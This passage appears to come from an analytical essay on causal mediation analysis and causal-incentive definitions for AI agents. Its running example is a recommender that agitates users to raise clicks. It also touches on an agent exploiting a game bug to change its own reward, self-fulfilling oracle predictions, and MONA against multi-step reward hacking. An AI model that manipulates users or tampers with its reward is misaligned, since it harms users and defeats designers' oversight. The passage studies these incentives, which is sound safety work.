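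*Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (Andrews and Didelez, 2020) gives another applied example of this kind of failure, with a simulation of the resulting bias.

An analyst can still calculate bounds on the indirect effect without assuming independence. In the recommender, 70% of users become agitated after the polarising post, and 40% would click on a neutral post if agitated. These two groups must share at least 10% of all users and can share at most 40%. Likewise, the 30% who stay calm and the 30% who would click if calm can share between 0% and 30% of all users. Adding these overlaps puts v(0,1) between 0.10 and 0.70, so the indirect effect lies between −0.22 and 0.38 and could be positive or negative. For the coins, the same reasoning gives a range from −0.5 to 0.5, and model A's indirect effect is 0.5.

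Robins and colleagues give the corresponding formula for the direct effect and call its bounds sharp, meaning that no narrower range follows from the data. Nabi and Benkeser report in *Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) that more recent work shows such bounds need not be sharp. They add that the bounds can be wide, although assuming the direction of an effect may narrow them. *Bounds for causal mediation effects* (2025) extends the method to two mediators in sequence.

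### When the decision affects a common cause

The analyst could adjust for sleep because the post had no influence on it. Suppose instead that the post affects whether the user reads the comments, and that reading them affects both his mood and his clicks. Reading the comments is then a common cause of M and U, so the analyst needs to adjust for it. But the analyst can't include it in W, because W must exclude anything the decision affects.

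To compute v(0,1), we need to know both whether a user would read the comments under the polarising post, which affects his opinion, and whether the same user would read those under the neutral post, which affects his clicks. Having background terms that are independent of each other doesn't help, because both facts depend on the same term.

In an extreme case, half of the users read the comments under either post. Readers always become agitated and nobody else does. After a neutral post, a user clicks only if he is an agitated reader or a calm non-reader, so everybody who sees it clicks. If the same people read the comments under both posts, giving them the opinion that the polarising post would have produced changes nothing, and the indirect effect is 0. If the polarising post instead attracts exactly those who would skip the comments under the neutral one, giving users that opinion produces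 only calm readers and agitated non-readers. Nobody clicks, and the indirect effect is −1. Experiments that show each user one post find 50% readers under each post in both cases.

Such a variable is called a recanting witness, after a witness who gives different accounts at different hearings. In 2005 Avin, Shpitser and Pearl took up the question Pearl had left open and showed that data cannot determine a path-specific effect when there is a recanting witness, even if the background terms are independent.

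Miles (2022) emphasises in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* that randomising the decision does not remove such a variable. He discusses HIV patients in Nigeria who took one of two drug combinations. The mediator was how reliably they took their pills, and the outcome was whether treatment failed to suppress the virus. Toxicity depends on the drug combination and can affect both pill-taking and the virus.

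One response, which Didelez and colleagues suggest, is to treat opinion and reading the comments as a joint mediator. That measures how much of the effect passes through either of them, which is a different quantity. Another is to assume that the decision and the mediator do not interact. Chen and Lin (2025), in *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect, and interventional indirect effect*, use this assumption to calculate the indirect effect as the total effect minus a controlled direct effect. They present this as a correction to a formula by Miles, to which they give a counterexample. The assumption fails here, because the recommender's controlled direct effect is −0.10 for calm users and 0.20 for agitated ones.

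### The dispute over cross-world assumptions

Pearl's independence condition is a cross-world assumption, which means it relates what a person would do under one decision to what the same person would do under another. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), a textbook, notes that no physical experiment can ensure it. Robins and colleagues consider comparing a trial that randomises both the decision and the mediator with one that randomises only the decision. If the outcomes differ, the mediator and the outcome have an ordinary common cause. If the outcomes match, the cross-world part of the assumption remains untested, though Robins and colleagues grant that a Bayesian would probably become more confident in it.

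Didelez and colleagues object more to the quantity itself than to the assumption. In their view, a natural effect has empirical meaning only if we can at least imagine interventions that would produce it. They show how to describe natural effects in terms of interventions that draw the mediator from a suitable distribution, but agree with Robins that real manipulations of this kind, like the altered CVs, are rare.

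Pearl's defence is that people should judge the causal graph instead of trying to judge the independence of counterfactuals directly. They should ask whether anything left out of the graph influences both the mediator and the outcome. If nothing does, the independence follows. This dispute reflects an older disagreement, which Chen and Lin summarise by its slogans. The statistician Paul Holland's was "no causation without manipulation", and Pearl replied, "Causation without manipulation? You bet!"

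The river-blindness study is a counterexample to the claim that no realistic process would satisfy the testable assumptions and violate the cross-world one. But it supports part of Pearl's defence. An analyst who includes the clinic, the suppressants and the inclination to accept care in the causal diagram will see that drug-taking and eyesight have a common cause, and will not apply the formula. If the analyst leaves them out, no trial of the drug and the clinic will reveal the mistake. Structural knowledge can therefore justify the cross-world assumption when the mechanism is well understood, as with software that the analyst wrote, but it is much weaker support for a claim about what agitates people.

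### Interventional effects

Many statisticians have responded by estimating something else. An interventional indirect effect replaces each person's own counterfactual mediator with a random draw from the distribution of that mediator among similar people:

E[U_{0,G_1}] − E[U_{0,G_0}]

G_1 is a random draw from the opinions that the polarising post produces, and G_0 is a random draw from those that the neutral post produces. In the simple case, this effect has the same formula as Pearl's, but it requires no cross-world assumption, because a random draw is independent of everything else about the user. The effect can still be estimated when there is a recanting witness, using a longer formula.

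It measures the result of a policy that reassigns opinions at random. Nabi and Benkeser doubt that anybody would carry out such a policy, because doctors rarely use randomised regimes of this kind. They add that the effect need not reflect any mechanism by which the treatment works. In the coin example, the effect is 0 in both models, although the natural indirect effect in model A is 0.5.

Miles shows that the interventional effect can also be nonzero when no individual has an indirect effect. Suppose that half of the users stay calm after either post, but would click on a neutral post if something else agitated them. The other half become agitated only after the polarising post, and never click on a neutral one. After a polarising post, neither half's clicks depend on mood. No user has an indirect effect, because the post does not affect the first half's mood and mood does not affect the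 second half's clicks. But when moods are drawn at random from G_1, half of the draws are "agitated", and half of those go to users who click on a neutral post when agitated, so the interventional effect is 0.25.

Miles quotes two defenders of interventional effects, VanderWeele and Tchetgen Tchetgen, who had considered such cases extremely unusual because they require that nobody whose mediator responds to the decision also has an outcome that responds to the mediator. Miles answers that if some people are in both groups, the interventional effect is valid evidence that mediation exists, but not of its direction. Even if the indirect effect has the same sign for everyone it affects, the interventional effect can have the opposite sign.

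### Separable effects

Interventional effects still require an intervention that sets the mediator, which is hard to imagine when the mediator is an opinion. Separable effects avoid this by splitting the decision into components. Robins and colleagues adapt one of Pearl's arguments to the imaginary smoking trial, with hypertension as the mediator and heart attacks as the outcome. Suppose nicotine causes heart attacks only by causing hypertension, and the rest of the smoke does not affect hypertension. Smokers of nicotine-free cigarettes would then have the blood pressure of people who had quit, while still inhaling the rest of the smoke. Their rate of heart attacks is the cross-world quantity in the natural direct effect, but it is now the result of something people can do. A trial can check the predicted rate once nicotine-free cigarettes are on sale.

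For the recommender, the components might be a post's wording and its topic. The designers can write a post with polarising wording on a neutral topic. If wording affects clicks only through agitation, and topic does not affect agitation, the extra clicks this post gets compared with the neutral post are the separable indirect effect.

Splitting the decision also reveals some hidden problems. In the river-blindness study, researchers could open a clinic for people who choose their own treatment. People's inclination to accept care would then affect both whether they take the drug and how well they see, and because both effects would occur in the same group, an experiment could detect the problem.

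Chen and Lin criticise the claim that separable effects measure mediation. An experiment can check only that wording has no average direct effect on clicks, so it would miss wording that directly attracts some users and repels an equal number. They prove that when the conditions are required to hold only on average, the separable effect can be nonzero even though no individual has an indirect effect. Requiring the components to stay separate for every individual makes the separable effect equal to the natural one, but no experiment can test that requirement, and it is stronger than Pearl's assumption of independent background terms. If there is a recanting witness, the analyst also has to decide which component influences it, and no choice recovers the full indirect effect.

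They conclude that the natural indirect effect is the most fundamental of the three measures, since it is zero whenever no individual has an indirect effect, without further assumptions. They also accept that the assumptions needed to estimate it are untestable. Their conclusion seems right as an account of what "through the mediator" means, but it doesn't help anyone choose between models A and B. Nabi and Benkeser are more favourable to separable effects, because the analyst has to specify the treatment's components and therefore say which modified treatment is of interest. Dividing a treatment into components can also be credible for a carefully engineered product such as a vaccine.

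Nabi and Benkeser also show how a natural effect could be observed without mixing worlds, using a susceptibility marker. This is a trait, present before the decision, that fixes what the mediator would be under one of the options. In the recommender example, users with the trait would always become agitated after the polarising post, and users without it would never become agitated after either post. The marker then equals M_1. If the designers could measure it, they could show everybody the neutral post, agitate only the users with the trait, and count the clicks. Such a marker can exist only if the polarising post would agitate everybody whom the neutral post would agitate, which rules out a marker for the two coins. Nabi and Benkeser do not claim that these conditions are plausible in most settings.

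### Running a simulator with a shared seed

If the equations are known, as in a simulated environment for training an agent, none of these substitutes is necessary. Pearl defines the indirect effect for a single unit first, with its background terms fixed, and then averages over units. A simulator can follow that definition directly, because a random seed fixes the background terms and the programmer can reuse it:

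1. Pick a seed, run the chosen decision and record the utility.
2. Run the alternative decision with the same seed and record the mediator.
3. Run the chosen decision again with the same seed, but force the mediator to the value from step 2, and record the utility.
4. Subtract the utility in step 1 from the utility in step 3. Repeat with many seeds and average the differences.

Suppose the chosen decision is the polarising post. The user with E_M = 50 and E_U = 50 clicks only if he sees that post while agitated. He clicks in step 1. Step 2 records that he is calm, so he does not click in step 3, and his difference is −1. The average difference over all users is −0.20, which is the natural indirect effect of switching from the polarising post to the neutral one.

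If step 3 used a new seed, the forced mediator would be a random draw, and the procedure would estimate an interventional effect instead. The recommender's average would still be −0.20 because its background terms are independent. In model A, with D = 0 as the chosen decision, the shared seed gives the correct value of 0.5, but a new seed gives 0. A recanting witness doesn't prevent estimation with a shared seed, because the program computes that variable's value under both decisions.

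Runs that start from the same seed can still end up with different background noise. Many programs draw all their random numbers from a single stream, so if the polarising post triggers one extra draw, every later event in that run gets a different number. Giving each background term its own stream prevents this. Forcing the mediator should also leave the random numbers for all other variables unchanged.

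The procedure fails when the mediator is a real person's opinion. Nobody can return a user to the state he was in before he read a post, and anything that forces an opinion on him may affect his clicks in other ways. His actual opinion can only be measured indirectly, for example through survey answers. A company can run the four steps on simulated users, but the result then depends on the equations it chose. Two simulators might differ in whether the same people read the comments under both posts, and both could fit the company's records perfectly yet give different indirect effects. Designers who rely on either one are inferring what a user would have thought after a post he never saw, which his behaviour cannot confirm.

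## Reading an indirect effect as an incentive

A recommender has a reason to agitate users only if its posts can agitate them and their agitation affects its clicks. A natural indirect effect captures both conditions because it measures how the decision changes the mediator and how that change affects utility. Researchers first defined incentives with a simpler measure that ignores whether the agent can influence the variable.

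### Value of control

Decision analysts ask how much a decision-maker would gain from being able to set a variable directly, and call the gain the variable's value of control. Everitt and colleagues formalise this ability as permission to replace the variable's equation with any function g of the same inputs. The variable has positive value of control if the agent can earn more with this permission than without it:

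max_π E[U] < max_{π,g} E[U_g]

Here π ranges over policies. Without permission to set opinions, the recommender can get at most 0.48 clicks per user. With permission, it would show the polarising post and agitate everybody, which would get 0.60 clicks per user. The value of control for opinion is therefore 0.12.

The value of control can be calculated the same way for variables the agent cannot influence. Suppose the 20% of users who are agitated after either post are the ones who arrived agitated. A recommender that could make everybody arrive agitated would also earn 0.60, so arrival mood also has a value of control of 0.12. But no post can change the mood a user arrived in. In a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, Everitt, Fox and colleagues give the example of Mr Jones, who waters his lawn with a sprinkler. He would gain from controlling the weather, which affects how green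 his grass is, but his sprinkler has no influence on the weather.

In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) called positive value of control an "intervention incentive". They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive on a variable exactly when a directed path leads from the variable to a utility, after one deletes the arrows from any observations that add nothing to the agent's other observations. Their main example is a system that uses the step count from a fitness tracker to recommend a calorie intake, with the aim of improving the user's fitness. The system would gain from controlling the user's physical activity, which affects fitness directly, and from better tracker firmware, because a more accurate step count would improve its recommendations. It would gain nothing from improving an estimate of walking distance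 computed from the step count alone, because an optimal recommendation can ignore that estimate.

Everitt and colleagues already noted in their 2019 paper that an agent may be unable to influence a variable with an intervention incentive. For example, we may wish that gravity were weaker, but we can't weaken it. They still considered the concept useful because a model is often only an approximation. They mention a demonstration that the right sequence of moves in Super Mario can make the game run arbitrary code, which an agent could in principle use to change its own reward. A designer drawing a diagram of the game would probably leave out the arrow from the moves to the reward mechanism. Value of control can show where such a missing arrow would be dangerous.

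If the diagram is right, an intervention incentive is much less useful for predicting what an agent will do. The 2019 paper discusses a question-answering system that earns reward for correct predictions. If people read its prediction that a company will go bankrupt, investors may lose confidence and make the prediction come true. One proposed remedy, the counterfactual oracle, decides at random whether anybody reads the answer, and rewards accuracy only when nobody does. Even then, the state of the world affects the reward, so there is still an intervention incentive on it. But the design's safety depends on the fact that an unread answer can't change the world.

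### Adding the agent's ability

In 2020, Carey and colleagues explicitly objected that, under the 2019 definition, a chess program always has an intervention incentive on its opponent's immediate resignation, even if the program cannot cause it. In their lecture example, the lecturer would gain from controlling both student illness and attendance, but putting the lecture online affects only attendance. They therefore proposed a "control incentive", which considers only changes to a variable that the agent's decisions could produce.

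Write U_{X_d} for the utility when the agent still acts on its policy but a variable X takes the value it would have had under the decision d. There is a control incentive on X if:

- for every optimal policy π*,
- there is some decision context that occurs with positive probability, and
- some alternative decision d, such that
- E[U_{X_d} | context] ≠ E[U | context], where both expectations assume that the agent follows π*.

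A decision context is a set of values for everything the agent observes before it chooses. The 2021 paper renamed the concept "instrumental control incentive", because controlling X is a means of obtaining utility. Everitt and colleagues write there that "an instrumental control incentive corresponds to a natural indirect effect" in Pearl's sense, from the decision to utility through X. In the notation used so far, if the agent observes nothing and its optimal decision is r, the condition is that v(r, d) − v(r, r) is nonzero for some d.

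The clause about contexts matters when the agent can observe something. Suppose the recommender can see whether each user arrives calm or agitated. Users who arrive agitated stay agitated after either post, so the recommender has no influence on their opinions and no incentive in that context. Of the 80% who arrive calm, the neutral post agitates nobody and the polarising post agitates 62.5%. The polarising post still gets more clicks from them, averaging 0.375 × 0.20 + 0.625 × 0.60 = 0.45, against 0.30 for the neutral post. If these users saw the polarising post but stayed calm, they would click 0.20 times on average. The indirect effect in this context is therefore 0.20 − 0.45 = −0.25, and one such context is enough for an incentive.

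The 2021 definition doesn't specify whether the inequality must hold for some alternative decision d or for every d. It can't be every d, because d could then be the decision the agent already makes, and giving X the value it already has changes nothing. But even if the inequality only has to hold for some d, choosing d separately for each policy is different from choosing one d for all of them.

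For example, suppose the neutral post calms everybody, the polarising post agitates everybody, and each post gets a click only from users in the mood it produces. Both posts earn one click per user, so every policy is optimal. A recommender that always shows one post would lose all its clicks if users had the mood the other post produces. Every policy therefore relies on its influence on mood. The 2020 definition gives the right answer because d can depend on the policy. If we had to choose a single d for all policies, there would be no incentive, because setting d = 0 makes no difference to a recommender that always shows the neutral post, and setting d = 1 makes no difference to one that always shows the polarising post. The 2020 order of the quantifiers therefore seems better.

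Under the 2020 definition, the context can also vary from one optimal policy to another, whereas the 2021 definition requires the inequality to hold in the same context for all optimal policies. With a single decision, this makes no difference. If every context had some optimal way of acting that showed no indirect effect, the agent could combine these into one optimal policy that showed no effect in any context, so there would be no incentive under either definition.

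### Running the test on the recommender

The recommender in the original example observes nothing and has only one optimal policy, which is to show everybody the polarising post. The only alternative decision is the neutral post. The test therefore compares v(1,1) = 0.48 with v(1,0) = 0.28. These are different, so there is an instrumental control incentive on opinion. Its size is 0.20 clicks per user, the total indirect effect found earlier, if we measure it by how much the recommender would lose. (The definition itself gives only a yes or no.)

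The optimal decision has to be the reference because the aim is to find out what the agent's choice relies on. Measured from the neutral post, the indirect effect was only 0.05. This is the gain from agitating people who are looking at the neutral post, which the recommender never shows.

In their post for the working group, Everitt and colleagues picture the test another way. They suppose that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through X and one that affects everything else. There is an incentive on X if the first copy affects utility. For the recommender, the first copy would choose which post's effect on opinion the user receives, and the second would choose the post on the screen. With the polarising post on the screen, the first copy's choice is worth 0.20 clicks.

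The definition requires only that the two expected utilities differ, so an agent can have an instrumental control incentive on a variable even when its influence on that variable lowers its utility. Suppose a polarising post agitates all users and gets 0.6 clicks per user, but would get 0.9 if they stayed calm. A neutral post leaves them calm and gets 0.5. The recommender's best choice is still the polarising post, although the agitation reduces clicks by 0.3 per user. There is an instrumental control incentive on opinion, because a recommender with two copies of its decision would use one of them to keep users calm. But nobody would describe this recommender as agitating users in order to get clicks. Anyone who wants to know whether an influence helps the agent should therefore report the sign of the indirect effect as well as whether it is zero.

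Whether there is an incentive can also depend on options that the agent never takes. If both posts agitated 70% of users, replacing one post's effect on opinion with the other's would leave expected clicks unchanged, so there would be no incentive. Adding a blank post that leaves everybody calm and gets no clicks would create an incentive of size 0.28, because polarising posts would get only 0.20 clicks from users with the opinions that the blank post produces. The recommender would never choose the blank post, but it counts as an alternative decision. This seems right, since the recommender does benefit from the agitation and could have avoided causing it. But an analyst therefore has to include realistic alternatives, such as showing nothing, before concluding that there is no incentive.

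### What the causal graph can rule out

An analyst who doesn't know the equations can still learn something from the diagram. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision through X to a utility:

D ⇢ X ⇢ U

A dashed arrow stands for any number of arrows in a row. "Admits" means that at least one model with this diagram has the incentive. In the recommender diagram, the path from posts to clicks goes through the users' influenced opinions, so an incentive on those opinions is possible. The users' original opinions have an arrow towards clicks but no arrow from the posts, so the criterion excludes them, although their value of control can be positive.

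The proof has two directions. Soundness means that there is no incentive without such a path. If the path is missing, either no directed path leads from D to X or none leads from X to any utility, because joining two such paths would produce the missing one.

- If D has no path to X, changing the decision changes none of X's causes. So X_d equals X for every setting of the background terms, and forcing X to take the value it already has leaves utility unchanged.
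- If X has no path to any utility, forcing X to take a different value can't change utility.

In both cases U_{X_d} equals U for every user, so the averages are equal in every context. The argument doesn't depend on the policy being optimal, so it also applies to a badly trained agent. It doesn't require any numbers either.

Completeness means that if the path exists, at least one model with this diagram has the incentive. We can prove this by constructing such a model. Let the agent choose D = 0 or D = 1, let every variable after D on the path copy the one before it, and set all other variables to 0. Then U = D, so the only optimal policy is to choose D = 1, which gives a utility of 1. Now suppose X instead takes the value X_d that it would have under the alternative d = 0. That value is 0, and the variables after X copy it to the utility. Expected utility falls from 1 to 0, so there is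 an incentive on X.

In the copying model, the agent already earns 1, the highest possible utility, so it would gain nothing from being able to set X. X therefore has zero value of control, but an instrumental control incentive of size 1. Everitt and colleagues call the instrumental control incentive a refinement of value of control. This is accurate for diagrams, since any path from D through X to a utility includes a path from X to that utility. In a particular model, however, the two measure different things. Value of control is what the agent would gain from additional power over X, while the size of the incentive is what it would lose if its decision no longer influenced X as it does now. For opinion in the recommender example, the value of control is 0.12 and the size of the incentive is 0.20.

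Under the theorem, a missing path rules out an incentive in every model with that diagram, but a path that is present shows only that an incentive is possible, because clicks could depend on the post alone in another model with the same diagram. The diagram also doesn't show how strong an incentive would be. A recommender that gains one click in a million from agitating users has the same diagram as one that gets all its clicks that way.

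*Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, the training method in *MONA* (2025), illustrates the difference. It is meant to reduce multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn reward in a way its designers did not intend. In the diagram for ordinary reinforcement learning, directed paths lead from each action through all later states to later rewards. In the diagram for a MONA agent, the paths from an action reach only the current state and its rewards. *MONA* uses the criterion to conclude that a MONA agent has no control incentive on later states or rewards when it chooses an action, while an ordinary agent has one on all of them. If the diagram is right, the conclusion about MONA agents follows from the criterion's soundness. The criterion does not establish the conclusion about ordinary agents, because the diagram shows only that they would have such incentives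 in some environments.

The proviso about the diagram matters because different diagrams can fit the same records. Suppose the polarising post always agitates users, the neutral post always calms them, and they click exactly when they are agitated. The records would look the same if users clicked on every polarising post regardless of mood. If agitation does drive the clicks, a modeller who draws an arrow from post to clicks but none from opinion to clicks can still predict the clicks under every policy, but will wrongly rule out an incentive on opinion. Everitt and colleagues discuss such a pair of diagrams and point out that designers often know part of the causal structure because they chose it, for example when they decided what the objective depends on. But designers do not choose how posts affect opinions or how opinions affect clicks.

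Even a correct diagram may be less reassuring than it seems. Carey and colleagues warn that the absence of an incentive on one variable means little in practice if another variable acts as a proxy for it. Suppose a recommender's objective depended on how long users argue in the comments, and not on their mood. There might be no path to utility through mood, but the posts that start the longest arguments could well be the ones that agitate people most.

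### When the test finds no incentive on a variable that matters

Even when we have the complete equations and not just the diagram, there is sometimes no incentive, under the definition, on a variable that plays a large part in what happens.

When optimal policies tie, there can be no incentive even though one of them has an indirect effect. Suppose a polarising post agitates everyone and gets a click only from agitated users, while a cartoon leaves everyone calm and gets a click from users in any mood. Both get one click per user, so always showing either one is optimal. Always showing the polarising post has an indirect effect through mood, because it would get no clicks if users had the mood that the cartoon produces. Always showing the cartoon has no such effect, since users click on it whatever their mood. The definition requires an indirect effect under every optimal policy, so there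 is no incentive on mood.

That answer is correct in that nothing in the objective forces the recommender to influence moods. But it does not help predict which post a trained recommender will show, and if the recommender learns to show the polarising one, all of its clicks will depend on agitating people. The answer would also change if even one user in a thousand ignored the cartoon, because always showing the polarising post would then be the only optimal policy, and there would be an incentive of size 1. Somebody worried about a particular trained system can avoid this problem by computing the indirect effect under the policy the system actually follows, whether or not it is optimal.

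The test can also miss a variable when another variable would produce the same effect. Suppose the polarising post makes every user both angry and afraid, and either emotion is enough to get a click. The neutral post causes neither emotion and gets no clicks. The recommender shows the polarising post and gets one click per user. If we set only anger to the value it would have had after the neutral post, users still click because they are afraid, and if we set only fear to its value after the neutral post, they still click because they are angry. The test therefore finds no incentive on either emotion, although the recommender gets all its clicks by upsetting users.

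The remedy is to test both variables together. If anger and fear both take the values they would have had after the neutral post, expected clicks fall from 1 to 0. The pair therefore has an incentive of size 1, even though the individual effects are both zero. The path criterion also extends to sets, where it requires a path through at least one member. Here the diagram is a better warning than the numerical test of one variable at a time, because it has a path through anger and another through fear.

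Testing every set of mediators quickly becomes impractical, since ten mediators have 1,023 non-empty subsets. Larger sets are also more likely to include a harmless variable that accounts for the whole effect. If a post gets clicks only because it is useful, testing usefulness and anger together will show an incentive, but so will testing usefulness alone. It makes sense to start with the variables the designers want to protect, test them as a group, and then check whether a smaller group gives the same result.

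Finally, effects on different users can cancel. Suppose the polarising post agitates everybody and the neutral post agitates nobody. Half of users click on the polarising post only if they are agitated, and the other half only if they are calm. In each half, 30% of users click on the neutral post, whatever their mood. The polarising post is the better choice, with 0.5 clicks per user against 0.3. If users saw the polarising post but stayed calm, the other half would click instead and the average would still be 0.5. The indirect effect is therefore zero and there is no incentive, even though every user's mood determines whether they click on the post they see.

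The answer is defensible as a description of this recommender's reasons, because agitating users brings it no more clicks on average than leaving them calm. But if the recommender learns to tell the two halves apart, it will show the polarising post only to users who click when agitated and the neutral post to everybody else, which raises its average to 0.65. In the first context, it would lose every click if its users stayed calm, so there is now an incentive of size 1, although only the recommender's information has changed. Designers who find no incentive should therefore repeat the test if they give the system more data about its users. If they have a simulator, they can also look at the differences for individual seeds before averaging them. Here, half of those differences would be −1 and the other half +1.

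## Telling side effects from deliberate control

A recommender can change its users' lives in ways that bring it no clicks. Suppose the posts affect family quarrels as well as opinions. A user quarrels with his family with probability 0.1 after a neutral post and 0.9 after a polarising one, and quarrelling doesn't affect whether he clicks. The only optimal policy is still to show everybody the polarising post. This policy gets 0.48 clicks per user and raises the share of users who quarrel from 10% to 90%.

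The recommender has no instrumental control incentive on quarrels. If users saw the polarising post but quarrelled only as often as they would after the neutral one, the recommender would still earn 0.48 clicks. The same conclusion follows from the diagram, which has an arrow from the post to quarrels but no path from quarrels to clicks. The quarrels are therefore a side effect of the decision, not a means of earning utility.

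That correctly explains why the recommender picks the polarising post, but the post still harms the families. Designers who want to prevent harm also need a concept that covers changes that do not help the recommender meet its objective.

### Impact incentives

Carey defines an impact incentive for this purpose. To apply it, an analyst chooses a baseline policy π', a function δ that measures the distance between two values of a variable, and a threshold c. There is an impact incentive on a variable W if every optimal policy π* moves W further than c from its baseline value:

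E[δ(W_{π*}, W_{π'})] > c

W_{π*} and W_{π'} are the values that W takes under the two policies when the background numbers are the same.

For the quarrels, let the baseline policy show everybody the neutral post. Let the distance be 1 if a user quarrels under only one of the two policies, and 0 otherwise. Suppose each user has a number from 1 to 100, and quarrels after a neutral post if their number is at most 10 and after a polarising post if it is at most 90. The two policies then have different results for the 80% of users with numbers from 11 to 90, so the expected distance is 0.8 and there is an impact incentive at any threshold below 0.8.

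(Carey's definition combines the average with the condition that the inequality hold for some setting of the background terms. Taken literally, one affected user would be enough, because nothing is left to average once every background term has a value. Averaging over users seems more useful for a system with millions of them.)

The result depends heavily on the baseline. If the company already shows everybody the polarising post and takes that as its baseline, the optimal policy changes nothing and there is no impact incentive, even if the post causes many family quarrels. If the baseline is to choose each user's post by tossing a coin, the expected distance is 0.4. Carey's example of a baseline is a set of inert posts, which would not change users' opinions.

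Measuring the distance also brings back the problem of comparing one person's responses to two different posts. If the variable is opinions instead of quarrels, with the same baseline and distance, the polarising post changes the mood of 50% of users in the one-number version of the recommender. In the two-number version, which no experiment can distinguish from the first, it changes the mood of 62%, agitating 56% and calming 6%. In discussing impact penalties, Carey suggests instead comparing the variable's distribution under the two policies, which experiments can measure. That comparison can miss changes that cancel out. If a post agitated half of the users and calmed the other half, the distribution of moods could stay the same even though every user's mood had changed.

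As with the instrumental control incentive, the diagram alone can rule out an impact incentive. Carey proves that a diagram with a single decision admits one on W if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to W and a directed path from the decision to some utility:

D ⇢ W and D ⇢ U

If no path leads from the decision D to W, then W is the same under every policy. If no path leads from D to a utility, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which leaves W unchanged. If both paths exist, we can build a model in which W and the utility U both equal D. The only optimal policy is then D = 1, which changes W whenever the baseline is D = 0.

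The path to the utility does not have to pass through W, so quarrels meet this criterion. Opinion meets it too, because any path from the decision through a variable to a utility contains both required paths. We therefore can't tell from an impact incentive alone whether a change is a means or a side effect. The same kind of change can be a means in one system and a side effect in another. Carey mentions persuasive videos that change users' preferences but that users would have clicked on even with their original preferences, so the recommender's clicks don't depend on the change.

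An impact incentive without an instrumental control incentive points to a side effect, although ties, redundant causes and cancelling effects can hide a control incentive. When both incentives are present, the agent may be using the variable to earn utility, or it may be tolerating an influence that lowers its utility.

### When the influence is a cost

Carey and colleagues mark attendance in their lecture example as a variable that the lecturer has an incentive to control, but they give no numbers. Suppose that the average test score is:

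score = 50 + (10 if the lecture is online) + 0.2 × attendance

Attendance is 80 if the lecture is offline and 50 if it is online. The possible combinations are:

- Offline: 50 + 0.2 × 80 = 66
- Online: 50 + 10 + 0.2 × 50 = 70
- Online, but with the attendance of the offline lecture: 50 + 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 76
- Offline, but with the attendance of the online lecture: 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 60

The lecturer puts the lecture online because this gives a score of 70, compared with 66 if she doesn't. If the lecture were online but attendance stayed at its offline level, the score would be 76. Because this differs from 70, there is an instrumental control incentive on attendance. But the fall in attendance lowers her score by six points, and she puts the lecture online despite it.

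The sign of the indirect effect shows that this influence lowers the agent's utility, but the sign alone doesn't show whether an influence explains the agent's choice. A polarising post might get nearly all of its lead over the neutral one from its headline and very little from agitation, and the sign would be the same as if agitation accounted for the whole lead. To find out what a choice depended on, we have to compare it with the alternative the agent turned down.

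### Intent as the reason for a choice

Research on moral judgement had already made a comparison of this kind. *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) starts from two versions of the trolley problem. In both, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and somebody can throw a switch that sends it onto another track, where it will hit one man. In the first version, the other track leads away from the five. In the second, it loops back towards them, and they survive only because hitting the man stops the trolley. Throwing the switch kills one man and saves five people in both versions, but people judge it less permissible when the track loops back.

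The doctrine of double effect permits an action with good and bad effects only if the agent does not intend the bad effects, as an end or as a means, and the good effects outweigh them. Applying the doctrine therefore requires a way to separate what the agent intends from what it merely foresees.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues use an influence diagram to tell intended outcomes from side effects. They find the optimal policy and the outcomes the agent can foresee from it, then remove some of the nodes and find the optimal policy again. If the policy changes, the agent intended the outcomes at those nodes, provided that no smaller group of nodes would also have changed it. In the trolley cases, each life is worth one unit of utility, and throwing the switch slightly reduces utility. When the side track leads away, removing the one man from the diagram doesn't change the policy, because the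 agent would still throw the switch to save the five. Removing the five does change it, because saving them was the only reason to throw the switch. When the side track loops back, removing the collision with the man also changes the policy, because nothing would then stop the trolley. Removing only his death doesn't change the policy, so the agent intends to hit the man but not to kill him.

In an online test of the model, 100 people saw 11 versions of the trolley problem, with one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother on the tracks. The agent always threw the switch. In every version, participants were more likely to think that he did it to save the people on the main track than to kill those on the side track. The model also has to infer what the agent wants, since he might, for example, hate his brother. The correlation between its predictions and the participants' average answers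 was 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and 0.95 with three.

This is good evidence that people infer intentions from what a choice reveals about somebody's preferences. It is weaker evidence about means and side effects, because all 11 versions used the track that leads away. For the loop, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues relied on judgements that other researchers had published.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, defined intention by guaranteeing a variable's value instead of removing nodes. Suppose an agent chooses one action over another, and we guarantee that a variable will take the value the chosen action gives it, whatever the agent does. If the rejected action would then be at least as good, the agent intended to affect that variable.

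In one example, Louis plants a bomb where his cousin Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Louis wants an inheritance, and Rufus is in the way, but planting the bomb could send Louis to jail. If Rufus were going to die anyway, Louis would not plant the bomb, so he intends to affect whether Rufus dies. If Sibella were going to die anyway, he would still plant it, so her death is a side effect.

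If Louis plants a bomb because he wants two people dead, guaranteeing one death still leaves him a reason to plant it, so a test of one variable at a time would find no intent at all. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore count a variable as intended if it belongs to a larger set of variables, and guaranteeing the outcomes of that whole set would make the rejected action at least as good as the chosen one. No smaller part of the set may be enough, because otherwise one could add any side effect to the set and call it intended.

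The verdict depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner describe a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic at 1 and pays 1 in overheads for running a programme. His options are:

- Programme 1: 5 schools and 4 clinics, worth 5 + 4 − 1 = 8
- Programme 2: 2 schools and 5 clinics, worth 2 + 5 − 1 = 6
- Doing nothing, worth 0

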